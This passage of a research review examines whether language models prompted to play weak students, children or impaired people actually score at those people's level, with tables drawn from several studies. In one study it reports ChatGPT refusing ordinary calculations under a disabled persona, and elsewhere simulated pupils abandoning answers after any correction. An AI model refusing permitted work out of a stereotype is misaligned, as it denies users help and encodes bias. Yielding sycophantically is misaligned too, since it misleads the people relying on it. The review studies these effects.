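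Salewski and colleagues also tried neutral personas such as "person" and "average student". In computer security, world religions and human aging, three of the four exams they show separately, even experts from unrelated fields beat the neutral personas. The word "expert" may simply have improved Vicuna's answers, and improved them more when the field matched the question. That would make the model look as if it were withholding knowledge that its character lacks, even if it wasn't. In the fourth exam, high school macroeconomics, the matching expert scored close to chance and no better than experts from unrelated fields. Vicuna could not answer these questions well under any persona, so it had no ability to lower.

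In *Using LLMs to simulate students' responses to exam questions* (2024), Benedetto and colleagues developed a prompt that made GPT-3.5 answer as a student of a stated level, from weak to strong. They tested the prompt on science exams and English reading comprehension, and it also worked on questions they had not used while writing it. It did not work well on other models, including GPT-4, and they concluded that each model needs its own prompt.

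This result counts against the idea that describing a character well is enough to make a model take on the character's limits. GPT-4 was the more capable model and should have understood "a weak student" at least as well as GPT-3.5 did. The prompt seems to have worked partly because of quirks in one version of GPT-3.5.

Getting the levels in the right order is also easier than matching real students. A simulated weak student can score below a simulated strong one even if both score far above the students they represent or struggle with different questions than those students do. Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues later acknowledged in *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning* that earlier studies of this kind found only limited agreement with real students' response patterns. Srivatsa and colleagues likewise found no combination of model and prompt that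 matched average pupils across subjects and grades.

Wording can also change the result within a single model. In *Developing ChatGPT's Theory of Mind*, Marchetti, Di Dio and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the Sally–Anne test, a false-belief task much like the story about Maxi's chocolate. They asked it what it thought a three-year-old would answer and then, separately, told it to pretend to be a three-year-old.

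When asked for a prediction, ChatGPT wrongly credited the child with understanding false beliefs, reasoning that three-year-olds may assume an object "remains where it was last seen". A similar mistake led the simulated two-year-old to name the cupboard by accident.

Marchetti and colleagues report that ChatGPT, told to pretend to be a three-year-old, "answered correctly" and gave an adequate justification. This could mean that the model gave the right answer for the story, so the simulated child did better than a real three-year-old would. It could also mean that the model gave the wrong answer expected of a three-year-old, in which case pretending worked better than predicting. The result for a four-year-old favours the first reading. The model "correctly answered the false-belief question" but added that children of this age may have difficulty understanding that beliefs can be false.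 A four-year-old would not talk about "children of this age", so the model had gone back to answering as an expert.

The article is an opinion piece and gives neither the number of repetitions nor the full replies, so it can't establish which instruction works better. But it suggests that researchers should not treat "what would a child say?" and "be a child" as interchangeable.

### Simulated adults who know too much

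The term hyper-accuracy comes from an experiment in which nobody asked the model to play a less able person. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had OpenAI's models take part in four classic studies as ordinary adults, each identified only by a title and a surname, such as Ms. Huang.

One of the studies concerned the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle value of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even when individual guesses are far off. Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions from an earlier experiment with 52 people and wrote five more. They put each question to 1,500 simulated people. In the prompt, they wrote that participants could not look anything up and should make their best guess if unsure.

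The table compares the real participants with Davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, and with GPT-4. It gives the median answer and, in brackets, the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers. A range of zero means at least half of the simulated people gave the same number.

| Question | Correct answer | Real people | Davinci | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
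| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100°C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Length of a year on Mars, in Earth days | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

Nearly all the people GPT-4 simulated gave the correct melting point of aluminium. Most real people don't know it, and their guesses differ by hundreds of degrees, so GPT-4 got both the average and the spread of human answers wrong. With text-davinci-003, an earlier model, most of the simulated people gave the exact answer to every one of the ten questions.

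Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause, because it makes models more truthful. The results for successive OpenAI models were consistent with this, but the company had not published enough detail about the models to confirm or rule it out. Davinci's answers were less accurate, but that may be because it didn't know the facts. Its median answer for the number of chromosomes in a dog was 16, and the correct number is 78. Its answers also varied much more than real people's on three of the five questions, and less on the other two.

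The same problem affects the apparent best match between the models and the real participants. The participants' median answer for the length of a year on Mars was 365 days, which suggests that many of them gave the length of a year on Earth. Two older OpenAI models had median answers of 365 and 366 days. They may have been simulating a typical human error, or they may have made the error themselves.

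The personas were also thin. A surname gives almost no information about what somebody knows, so the experiment shows what these models assume about an unspecified adult, but not that they would ignore a description of someone who knows little. Aher and colleagues give one informal example that comes closer to testing this. They asked GPT-4 for a story about Alice, a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is and how long it would take to get there, and told it to include her estimates. Alice has overheard her father say that the moon is 238,900 miles away. She divides this by the speed of the family car, partly by counting on her fingers and toes, and gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days. Both results are correct, and although GPT-4 gave a plausible reason for her to know the distance, it gave none for her ability to do long division.

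Another of the four studies gave the opposite result. It used garden path sentences, which are grammatical but lead readers to a wrong interpretation at first, such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" (Anna is dressing herself). People have trouble with such sentences, and so did the participants simulated by the strongest of the five models, who judged them ungrammatical much more often than the same sentences with a clarifying comma. Smaller models showed the difference less clearly or hardly at all. The effect also appeared with 24 new sentences, so the model was not just repeating published examples.

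More capable models thus simulated participants who read sentences more like real people but recalled facts less like them. A language model may itself have trouble with garden path sentences, in which case Ms. Huang's mistake was the model's own and not an imitation of a human limit. The results therefore don't necessarily show that the model could imitate one limit but not the other.

### Stereotypes and real impairments

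When a persona lowers a model's score, the drop may have nothing to do with the people the persona represents. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 nineteen personas that differed in race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested each on 24 sets of questions. With the persona "a human", the model did about as well as with no persona. As "a physically-disabled person" or "a religious person", it scored over 35% lower. This is a relative drop, such as from 60% correct to 39%.

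The disabled persona did significantly worse than the human persona on 23 of the 24 sets, and its accuracy on high school world history fell by 64%. Physical disability doesn't make people know less history, so the model was reproducing a stereotype. A three-year-old who fails a false-belief task, by contrast, has a real limit that a model can imitate well or badly. When Gupta and colleagues asked the model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered no.

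None of the three wordings of the instructions described a persona as less able. One told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", and the other two told it to stay true to the persona's nature or characteristics. These instructions prompted the model to consider what such a person could do, but the low estimate came from the model.

Many of the lost points came from refusals. ChatGPT would reply that, as a physically disabled person, it could not do the calculation, and such replies made up 58% of that persona's errors. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would make these refusals look like low ability, but a real person who finds a multiple-choice question too hard can still guess.

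Refusals were only part of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas on questions that the model had attempted as both. On college mathematics, the model was still 39% less accurate as a supporter of Donald Trump than as a supporter of Barack Obama. Although instructed to show its work, it gave no hint that the persona was the reason for its extra mistakes. A persona can therefore affect how a model works through a problem as well as how it presents the answer.

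Telling the model not to make assumptions about the persona had little effect and sometimes made matters worse. But when Gupta and colleagues changed "a physically-disabled person" to "a physically-disabled historian", and did the same for the able-bodied persona, the gap between the two on history questions shrank from 71% to 2.5%. In law the gap almost vanished, and in physics it fell from 26% to 12%. A simulator theorist would say that the historian is a different character with different abilities. It is equally natural to say that the model had the knowledge all along and that the persona determined whether the model used it.

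The results for combined personas are harder to explain as a simulation of real limits. "A physically-disabled religious person" scored higher than either a physically disabled person or a religious person. If each description took away some ability, the two together should have taken away at least as much as either alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when only one half of the description triggers a stereotype on a question, the other half weakens it.

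Salewski and colleagues found a similar bias when language models described birds and cars. The classifier did better with ChatGPT's descriptions when ChatGPT posed as a white person than when it posed as a black person. The persona changed performance in both studies, but researchers would need data on the people being simulated to tell whether the simulation was accurate.

The effect also varied between models. Gupta and colleagues tested twelve of the personas on three further models, using one instruction and one run. Scores differed significantly from the human persona's for all twelve personas on a later version of ChatGPT-3.5, ten on Llama-2 and only five on GPT-4-Turbo, where the differences were also smaller. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4-Turbo more thoroughly against such stereotypes. A more capable model may also be less likely to perform worse under any persona, including one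 with real limits. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all its personas should have scored the same.

In *The AI Imitation Game*, Wen, Peng and Chen (2025) gave six models a screening test for dementia called SAGE. They told the models to mimic the reasoning of other models, not people with dementia. This raised some scores and sometimes introduced incorrect reasoning from weaker models, which is the closest the study comes to lowering a model's ability.

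A low score on such a test also means something different for a model than for a person. Wen (2025), in a master's thesis with the same main title, reports that ChatGPT-4o scored 20 or 21 out of 22 points, while versions of the newer GPT-5 scored only 15 to 17. Models lost points on the date and time, recall and drawing a clock. A model may get the date wrong because it has no access to a calendar, whereas the same mistake in a person may be a sign of disorientation.

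In *Architectural Constraints in LLM-Simulated Cognitive Decline*, Pérez Elvira, Oltra Cucarella and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play ten healthy older people, ten with mild cognitive impairment and ten with Alzheimer's disease, and gave them a spoken-style battery of memory and language tests. Scores differed between the groups in eight of thirteen areas, falling as the simulated disease advanced. The Alzheimer's group's memory for events was worse by 4.71 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gap that large would leave an overlap of about 2%. Ten runs of similar descriptions probably vary less than ten real patients would.

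Pérez Elvira and colleagues also varied how they introduced the Alzheimer's patients, using a short description, a detailed biography or examples. The prompt changed the length of the simulated patients' stories, but their recall stayed about equally poor. The description of the patient must have lowered the score, because the same model recalled far more when it played healthy people. The researchers take the steady recall as a sign that the memory deficits come from the model's architecture and not from superficial role-play, but the architecture was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

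## The view that competence survives the disguise, and the position in between

In most of these experiments, giving a model a persona lowered its score. Many researchers who build simulated pupils put little weight on this, because a model can score lower and still have the right answer available. They think a persona prompt changes what a model writes without removing anything it has learned, and that this knowledge keeps appearing in its output.

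### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this problem the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. It arises when a broadly capable model has to behave like a learner who knows only part of a subject. The model writes fluently and makes plausible errors, but those errors don't follow from any defined state of knowledge.

Developers train general-purpose models to be capable, cooperative and quick to correct themselves. The argument is that once a model has learned a method for solving a type of problem, a prompt to play a novice cannot make it forget the method. The method still shapes the model's reasoning, so its errors are small departures from an expert's solution, whereas a child's subtraction errors come from what the child believes about subtraction.

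Suppose a simulated pupil answers 325 − 74 with 351, and the teacher asks for a check by adding 74 to 351. The sum is 425, not 325. A real pupil would see the problem only if they knew that addition undoes subtraction, and the description "a struggling eight-year-old" doesn't specify whether they do. Simulator theory predicts that the model will continue as one of the children who fit the description. According to the competence paradox, the model will supply the missing detail from its own knowledge, so the simulated pupil will spot the mistake and work out 251.

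Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, call much the same problem a "superhuman bias" and argue that more capable models are worse at simulating children. Their reading tests support this, but Xu and colleagues found that stronger models generally leaked less competence. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave each model a profile of the pupil's knowledge, while Balog and Bakken asked for a typical ten- or eleven-year-old. A stronger model may be better both at staying within a stated limit and at solving problems the prompt doesn't rule out.

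The argument is weakest where it moves from "cannot unknow" to "cannot simulate". Human experts can't unknow things either, and Yuan and colleagues themselves mention that experts can feign ignorance to make a student explain something. They object only that this takes too much labour. Supporters of the view therefore have to show that a model's knowledge affects what the character says or does, not only that the model still has it.

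### Writing down what the learner knows

Yuan and colleagues distinguish surface realism from epistemic fidelity. A simulated pupil has surface realism if it talks like a pupil and people rate it as lifelike, and epistemic fidelity if its behaviour follows from a particular state of knowledge. The difference matters in teacher training. If a simulated pupil masters a difficult idea after one simple hint, the conversation may feel real, but the trainee learns to rely on hints that would not work in a classroom.

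For epistemic fidelity, Yuan and colleagues set three requirements, which Raphael, the simulated pupil who doesn't understand borrowing, can illustrate:

- He should make his characteristic mistake on every problem where it applies.
- His explanations should fit the same misunderstanding, and both should stay stable when the wording changes or the conversation goes on.
- He should perform at his assumed level elsewhere. He should solve 325 − 13, which needs no borrowing, and should neither use an expert's shortcut nor make random errors.

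Yuan and colleagues want developers to publish an explicit specification of the learner's knowledge, covering what the learner can use at a given moment, where the errors come from and how instruction changes either of these. They define five levels of detail for the specification.

| Level | What the developers state | Example for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No limits | "You are a struggling Grade 3 pupil" |
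| E1 | What the learner doesn't know, and what enforces this limit | The pupil can't subtract when a column needs borrowing |
| E2 | A measure of the learner's state, and a rule for updating it | A mastery score for borrowing rises after each successful attempt |
| E3 | The misconceptions that produce the errors | The pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column |
| E4 | The real data behind the learner's state and its changes | Records of real pupils determine how often the error occurs and how fast it fades |

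The levels are cumulative, so a system that qualifies for E3 must also meet the requirements of E1 and E2. Yuan and colleagues do not apply this rule consistently. They place Generative Students, a system by Lu and Wang, at E3 because it lists the concepts that each simulated student has mastered, doesn't know or confuses. But E2 requires a rule for updating these lists, and their description of the system gives none. A stable misconception and the ability to learn are better treated as separate properties, since a simulated student can have either without the other.

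A specification makes a simulation easier to check, because anyone can compare Raphael's answers with the stated misconception, but it can't ensure that the model follows it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes developers can enforce strict limits on knowledge, and that fragile prompts and opaque commercial models may prevent this. Their paper draws on a review of 73 earlier papers and reports no experiments, so it doesn't establish how often the paradox occurs or whether a specification reduces it.

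### Four possible causes

**Post-training rewards correct and helpful answers.** Researchers have tested this cause mostly on behaviour other than low ability. Binz and colleagues, as described earlier, found that base models predict people's responses in psychological experiments better than post-trained versions do. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models on recorded conversations and also found that the base models came closer to what people had written. They argue that post-training replaces a base model's many possible speakers with one consistent voice.

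*SimBench* (2025) found, however, that base models were more accurate on questions that divided people, while instruction-trained models did better where most people agreed. If the same holds for exams, post-training should reduce accuracy most on questions that about half a class gets wrong, and little on those that nearly everyone gets right.

The training objective also matters. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model with additional training on human responses, and found that it predicted people better even on tasks it had not seen. None of these studies had a base model and its post-trained version play the same weak pupil, which would be the direct test.

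A model may fail to imitate a less able person because the correct answer is already available to it. A base model may also be able to subtract, so if this is the cause, its competence should show even before post-training. Simulator theorists who blame post-training expect a base model to imitate less able people much better than a post-trained one.

There is some evidence for this cause, but most of it has other possible explanations. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten open models simulate whole classes of pupils. Models weaker at mathematics were often better at predicting which questions real pupils find hard. The pattern is uneven, though, as Gemma-3-27B predicted far better than Llama-3-8B even though they solved similar shares of the questions themselves (83% and 81%).

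*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) found that simulated pupils gave up a wrong answer after almost any correction, even one aimed at a different mistake, and that stronger models distinguished least between relevant and irrelevant corrections. The prompts stated the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models may have behaved this way partly because they lacked information, as well as because they knew too much.

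The most direct test is to remove the knowledge itself. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) uses machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove selected knowledge. The altered model answered questions about Python programming more like a novice than models given only a prompt. This supports the view that prompted models are poor novices because they keep the knowledge they are meant to lack, provided that unlearning did not also damage abilities a novice should have.

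The prompt describes a type of person but not what that person knows. Kang and colleagues note that a short description fits many people, so two runs of the same prompt can produce people who contradict each other without the model having made a mistake. On this account, a fuller description should help.

*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested several fuller descriptions. Written limits on knowledge and reasoning, based on Yuan and colleagues' specification, changed the scores very little. A real learner's earlier record helped rank students, but their simulated scores stayed bunched together. The large improvement came when the model first had to predict, in the third person, how this learner would handle the next question. Missing information is therefore part of the problem, but adding it to the prompt was not enough.

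Jiang and colleagues explain that acting as a weak student requires a model to suppress its knowledge, whereas predicting the student's mistake lets the model use that knowledge. This explanation would also fit the earlier finding that GPT-4 simulated children best when told it was an expert in child development.

**Text by people of low ability is scarce or cleaned up.** This possible cause is untested. Developers filter training text for quality, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes a filter that treats Wikipedia, selected web pages and books as examples of good text and unsorted web pages as examples of bad. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that such filters may remove dialect and colloquial writing. They could plausibly also remove a child's misspelt homework, but neither work examines this. To test it properly, researchers could train two models on the same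 text, adding pupils' work for only one of them.

Filtering the training text could explain why even base models fall short at simulating people, but not why they do it better than their post-trained versions, since both learned from the same filtered text.

### The position in between

Some researchers accept that a model doesn't reliably simulate one particular weak student, but think groups of simulated students, or models with explicit limits, can be accurate enough for some purposes. This position is common in research on exam questions. For instance, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that simulated ability levels don't reliably match those of the intended students, but that the simulated answers still help predict which questions are difficult.

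The two findings are compatible. Suppose 80%, 60% and 40% of real pupils answer three questions correctly, and the figures for simulated pupils are 95%, 85% and 75%. The order is right, and the correlation is a perfect 1. But the simulated pupils score 25 points too high on average, and the gap between the easiest and hardest question is 20 points instead of 40. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) finds in the literature that simulations can partly recover the order of the questions but miss the level and spread of real results. Such simulations may be good enough to sort questions by difficulty, but not to predict how many pupils will fail.

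Averaging over a group of simulated students removes some of the noise in individual answers, but it can't remove an error they all share, such as knowing too much, however large the group is. The average can also be accurate when the individual simulations are not. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites simulated "twins" of real people that matched their answers fairly well overall, but whose responses to new material correlated with those of the real people at only about 0.20.

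Balog and Bakken put an explicit limit on how much of a text the model can use when it answers. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a separate program decide whether the simulated student answers correctly, and the model only writes a matching explanation. Both methods produced more suitable scores than a persona prompt alone. But these results are little evidence of whether a model can lower its own ability, because the limits come from outside the model.

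The main difficulty for the intermediate position is knowing when a simulation is accurate enough. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that one earlier success depended on real students' responses to match the models' abilities to those of the students. They also warn that making a model's answers worse doesn't make it simulate a student accurately. Simulation saves much less work if every new kind of question needs fresh data from real students.

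How accurate a simulation needs to be also depends on its use. Yuan and colleagues discuss GPTeach, which teaching assistants use to practise with simulated programming students. The simulated students sometimes solved the problem too quickly, but the system was valuable mainly for the social pressure of the conversation. The same fault would ruin an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

### Where the views part

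Simulator theory predicts that a suitable prompt will lower a model's scores to the level of the person it plays. If competence survives the disguise, scores should stay near the model's own level, or fall by an amount that has little to do with the persona. On the intermediate position, groups should get the order of questions or students roughly right even where the level of the scores is wrong. Deciding between these predictions requires real people's results on the same questions.

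A simulated pupil with a real pupil's limits should make that pupil's mistakes and keep making them until something happens that would change the pupil's mind. If the model is using its own knowledge instead, its mistakes should be less consistent and disappear too easily. *BEAGLE* (2026) reports this pattern in programming, where models without added controls rarely repeated a type of error that real novices make again and again. Trainee teachers need a simulated pupil to make realistic errors, but someone who only wants to rank exam questions may not.

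It is hardest to settle whether the model sets its knowledge aside, because it could still be using that knowledge even if its scores and errors perfectly matched those of the people it simulates. Jiang and colleagues, for example, intend their model to use the right answer when it chooses a convincing wrong one. Whether a model does this matters little to someone who cares only about how the character behaves, but a great deal to anyone who wants to infer from a wrong answer what the model cannot do.

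## Whether scores fall to the level of the person imitated

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare simulated students with real test data. Some simulated students get nearly everything right, while some simulated classrooms predict rather well which questions real children find hard. Differences in what the researchers measured and how they worded their prompts explain most of this apparent conflict.

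### How far above real pupils the models score

The clearest evidence on the level of scores comes from Balog and Bakken, who used 71,789 answers from 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 in Norway. The pupils read short texts on screen and answered multiple-choice, true-or-false and checkbox questions about them. Reading tests are useful here because the text contains what a reader needs for the answer, so knowing more facts than a child gives a model less of an advantage.

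For each of 1,198 real children, a model simulated a pupil answering exactly the same questions. The prompt described a 5th-grade student in Norway who might not always answer correctly, and included an instruction to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old would.

| Who answered | Average score | Distance from the real pupils' scores | Correlation with real difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,198 real pupils | 68.7% | – | – |
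| 1,161 other real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.25 |

Real pupils got nearly a third of the questions wrong, while GPT-5.4 got about one in forty wrong. Balog and Bakken wrote the prompt in English, but this did not cause the gap, since translating it into Norwegian for two of the models changed the scores by only 0.3 points.

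Other research also suggests that scores don't fall to the level of the person imitated. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 scored 99.0% whichever persona it had. It also cites a study of a national school test in Brazil with 1,031 questions, where ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were.

### Why guessing came closer than any model

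The third column of the table compares whole sets of scores, not just averages. Balog and Bakken calculated the share of questions each pupil got right and looked at how these scores were distributed. They did the same for the simulated pupils and measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the share of real pupils whose scores fall in a given range, Q is the share of simulated pupils in that range, and the sums run over all ranges. In this form, the result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

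Suppose scores are divided into only two ranges, above and below 90%, and every simulated pupil scores above 90%. The divergence is 0.31 if half of the real pupils also score above 90%, and 0.76 if only a tenth do.

Two groups of real children also differ a little. To measure how much, Balog and Bakken split the 80 classes into two halves and compared them. The divergence was 0.006, which serves as a noise floor because there is no reason to expect simulated pupils to resemble real pupils more closely than other real pupils do. The best of the six models had a divergence from real pupils about a hundred times larger.

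Random guessing came closer to the distribution of pupils' scores than any model did. On average, guessers scored 31 points below the pupils and GPT-5.4 scored 29 points above them, but the guessers' scores were more spread out. Each child answered about thirty questions. Guessers get about 11 right on average, but by luck many get between 9 and 14, which overlaps with the scores of some of the weaker readers. A simulated pupil who is right 98.5% of the time will usually make at most one mistake in thirty questions, so nearly all the simulated pupils score in a narrow band at the top, where there are few real children.

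The scores varied so little partly because all 1,198 simulated pupils had the same description, while real classes contain strong and weak readers. Even a model that followed the description perfectly would have produced too few very high and very low scores. But a typical pupil should still score near 69%, so the shared description doesn't explain why the models scored above 95%.

A small divergence doesn't prove that a simulation is good. Balog and Bakken randomly changed correct answers from two models to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. The divergence fell from 0.679 to 0.102 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.713 to 0.093 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Most of it therefore came from the models' higher average score, which anyone who knows the pupils' average can correct afterwards. The altered answers still carried almost no information about which questions pupils find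 hard, because the changes were random.

### Whether a persona lowers the score at all

The main Norwegian comparison had no run without a persona, so it can't show whether the prompt lowered the scores slightly or not at all. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li and colleagues had each of 21 models answer questions without a persona and as a weak, an average and a strong student. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and both parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The prompts were very short. For the mathematics questions, the prompt described the weak student as "a weak student with low-level math proficiency", and the model then had to answer step by step.

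| Model and exam | No persona | Weak | Average | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medicine | 94.6% | 93.9% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5, English reading | 95.8% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5, SAT reading and writing | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5, SAT mathematics | 92.4% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT-3.5, medicine | 86.8% | 86.2% | 88.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-3.5, English reading | 63.2% | 62.8% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
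| GPT-3.5, SAT reading and writing | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5, SAT mathematics | 72.7% | 75.0% | 74.9% | 76.2% |

Across all models and exams, the weak-student persona changed the score by less than one point in 57 of 84 cases. Li and colleagues write that accuracy generally moved in the expected direction, but it fell in only 47 of the 84 cases. The largest fall was 5.5 points, for Llama-2-13B on the medical questions, and the largest rise was 3 points, for Phi-3 on SAT reading and writing. GPT-5 never lost more than one point when playing a weak student, and GPT-3.5 did better on both parts of the SAT as a weak student than without a persona.

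Asking GPT-5 to act as a weak student had little effect on how it answered questions, but a clearer effect when Li and colleagues asked it to rate their difficulty. Its ratings spread over a wider range, closer to that of the real difficulties, although it still underestimated them.

These results show the effect of a one-line description, but little about what a better prompt could do. Li and colleagues deliberately let the models infer what a weak student is like. They did not try examples of real students' mistakes or additional training. Thuy and colleagues report that simulated students matched real ones better when the prompt contained examples.

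Srivatsa and colleagues used longer instructions on US school tests and found much larger changes. The table shows the models' percentiles among real pupils, first without a persona and then with a prompt to answer as an average pupil of the grade. A perfect simulation of that pupil would score at the 50th percentile.

| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
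|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 98.9 → 98.4 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 94.9 → 53.3 | 65.1 → 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 → 97.6 | 98.9 → 98.0 | 96.1 → 97.0 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 96.7 → 92.7 | 83.9 → 80.9 |
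| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 86.7 → 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 came close to the average pupil in several columns. In fourth-grade mathematics, its chance of correctly answering a question of middling difficulty fell from about 77% to 47% under the Rasch model, compared with 50% for an average pupil. In eighth-grade mathematics, however, GPT-3.5 ended up at the level of a weak pupil.

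Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell too far in every case. When it imitated an average fourth-grader, it scored at the 5th percentile in reading, while random guessing would have reached the 4th. The scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, hardly changed, and its score in twelfth-grade mathematics rose.

Averaged over all eleven models, the prompts brought scores closer to the 50th percentile in every subject and grade. In fourth-grade mathematics, the average distance from the 50th percentile fell from 40.5 to 27.5 points. A model 27.5 points away could still be scoring well above or well below the average pupil.

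A score near the 50th percentile doesn't always mean that the prompt worked. Llama-2-13B scored at the 48.6th percentile in twelfth-grade mathematics without any persona, so it matched the average pupil by coincidence. When it was told to be an average twelfth-grader, its score rose to the 66.5th percentile.

Both teams tested GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, but their results differed markedly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the weak persona never changed Qwen2.5-7B's score by more than about one point. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. Srivatsa and colleagues used three prompts, and the one that changed scores most asked for a wrong answer whenever an average pupil would probably fail. Li and colleagues told the model to work through the question step by step, which may have led it to the correct answer whatever its persona. This is a conjecture, because the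 exams also differed and neither team tried the other's prompts.

Balog and Bakken also found evidence that wording matters. They told two models to play a below-average reader who answers about 65–70% of questions correctly and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's score then came within 7 points of the real pupils' average, down from 29. Llama-3.3-70B mostly didn't follow the instruction, and its score stayed 28 points away.

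A recent model can therefore lower its score when the prompt specifies by how much. This counts against the strongest version of the view, that a model always keeps its full competence when imitating someone less able. It gives only limited support to simulator theory, because the prompt supplied the number that the simulation should have produced. The method also wouldn't help a test designer estimate children's scores, because the designer would already have to know that children get two-thirds of the questions right to write the prompt.

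### The right order at the wrong level

Acquaye and colleagues instead asked whether simulated pupils fail more often on the questions that real pupils find hard. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the same US testing programme as Srivatsa and colleagues. For each question, a model answered as a class of 300 pupils, with 75 at the programme's "below basic" level, 105 at "basic", 75 at "proficient" and 45 at "advanced". The prompts defined each level and told the model to forget that it was an AI.

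The researchers compared the share of simulated pupils who answered each question correctly with the share of real ones. When they averaged the results of three of Google's openly available Gemma models, the correlations were 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. They chose these three models because they had done best, which somewhat inflates the figures. But averaging all ten models still gave correlations between 0.72 and 0.74.

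The personas' simulated ability also rose at each step from "below basic" to "advanced", so the descriptions had more effect than the words "weak" and "strong" had in Li and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the descriptions were longer and covered what pupils at each level can and can't do.

Simulation also worked better than asking for estimates directly. When Acquaye and colleagues asked the same models what percentage of pupils would answer a question correctly, the correlations with the real percentages were close to zero. They take this as a sign that the models had not memorised the published results, although the questions are public. Li and colleagues had more success with direct ratings, which correlated with the difficulty of SAT mathematics questions at 0.41 on average. Their prompts for this task included the correct answer, which may have helped.

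These correlations don't show that simulated pupils score at the right level. Even simulated rates of 98%, 95% and 91% would correlate at about 0.997 with real rates of 80%, 60% and 40%.

Acquaye and colleagues chose correlation to test whether the simulation preserves the relative order of the questions. How high a simulated class scores also depends on how many weak and strong pupils it contains, and the researchers fixed these numbers in advance. A different mix would give different scores even if every pupil were simulated perfectly.

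Level and order are separate measures, but very high scores make the order of difficulty harder to detect. If 95% of simulated pupils answer a question correctly, the result will typically vary by chance by about 3 points in a class of 50 and a little over 1 point in a class of 300. A small class could therefore put two questions with simulated rates of 98% and 95% in the wrong order, whereas the 20-point gap between real rates of 80% and 60% would easily stand out. Acquaye and colleagues found that larger classes gave better results. With one Gemma model, the correlation for grade 4 rose from 0.62 with 50 simulated pupils to 0.69 with 300.

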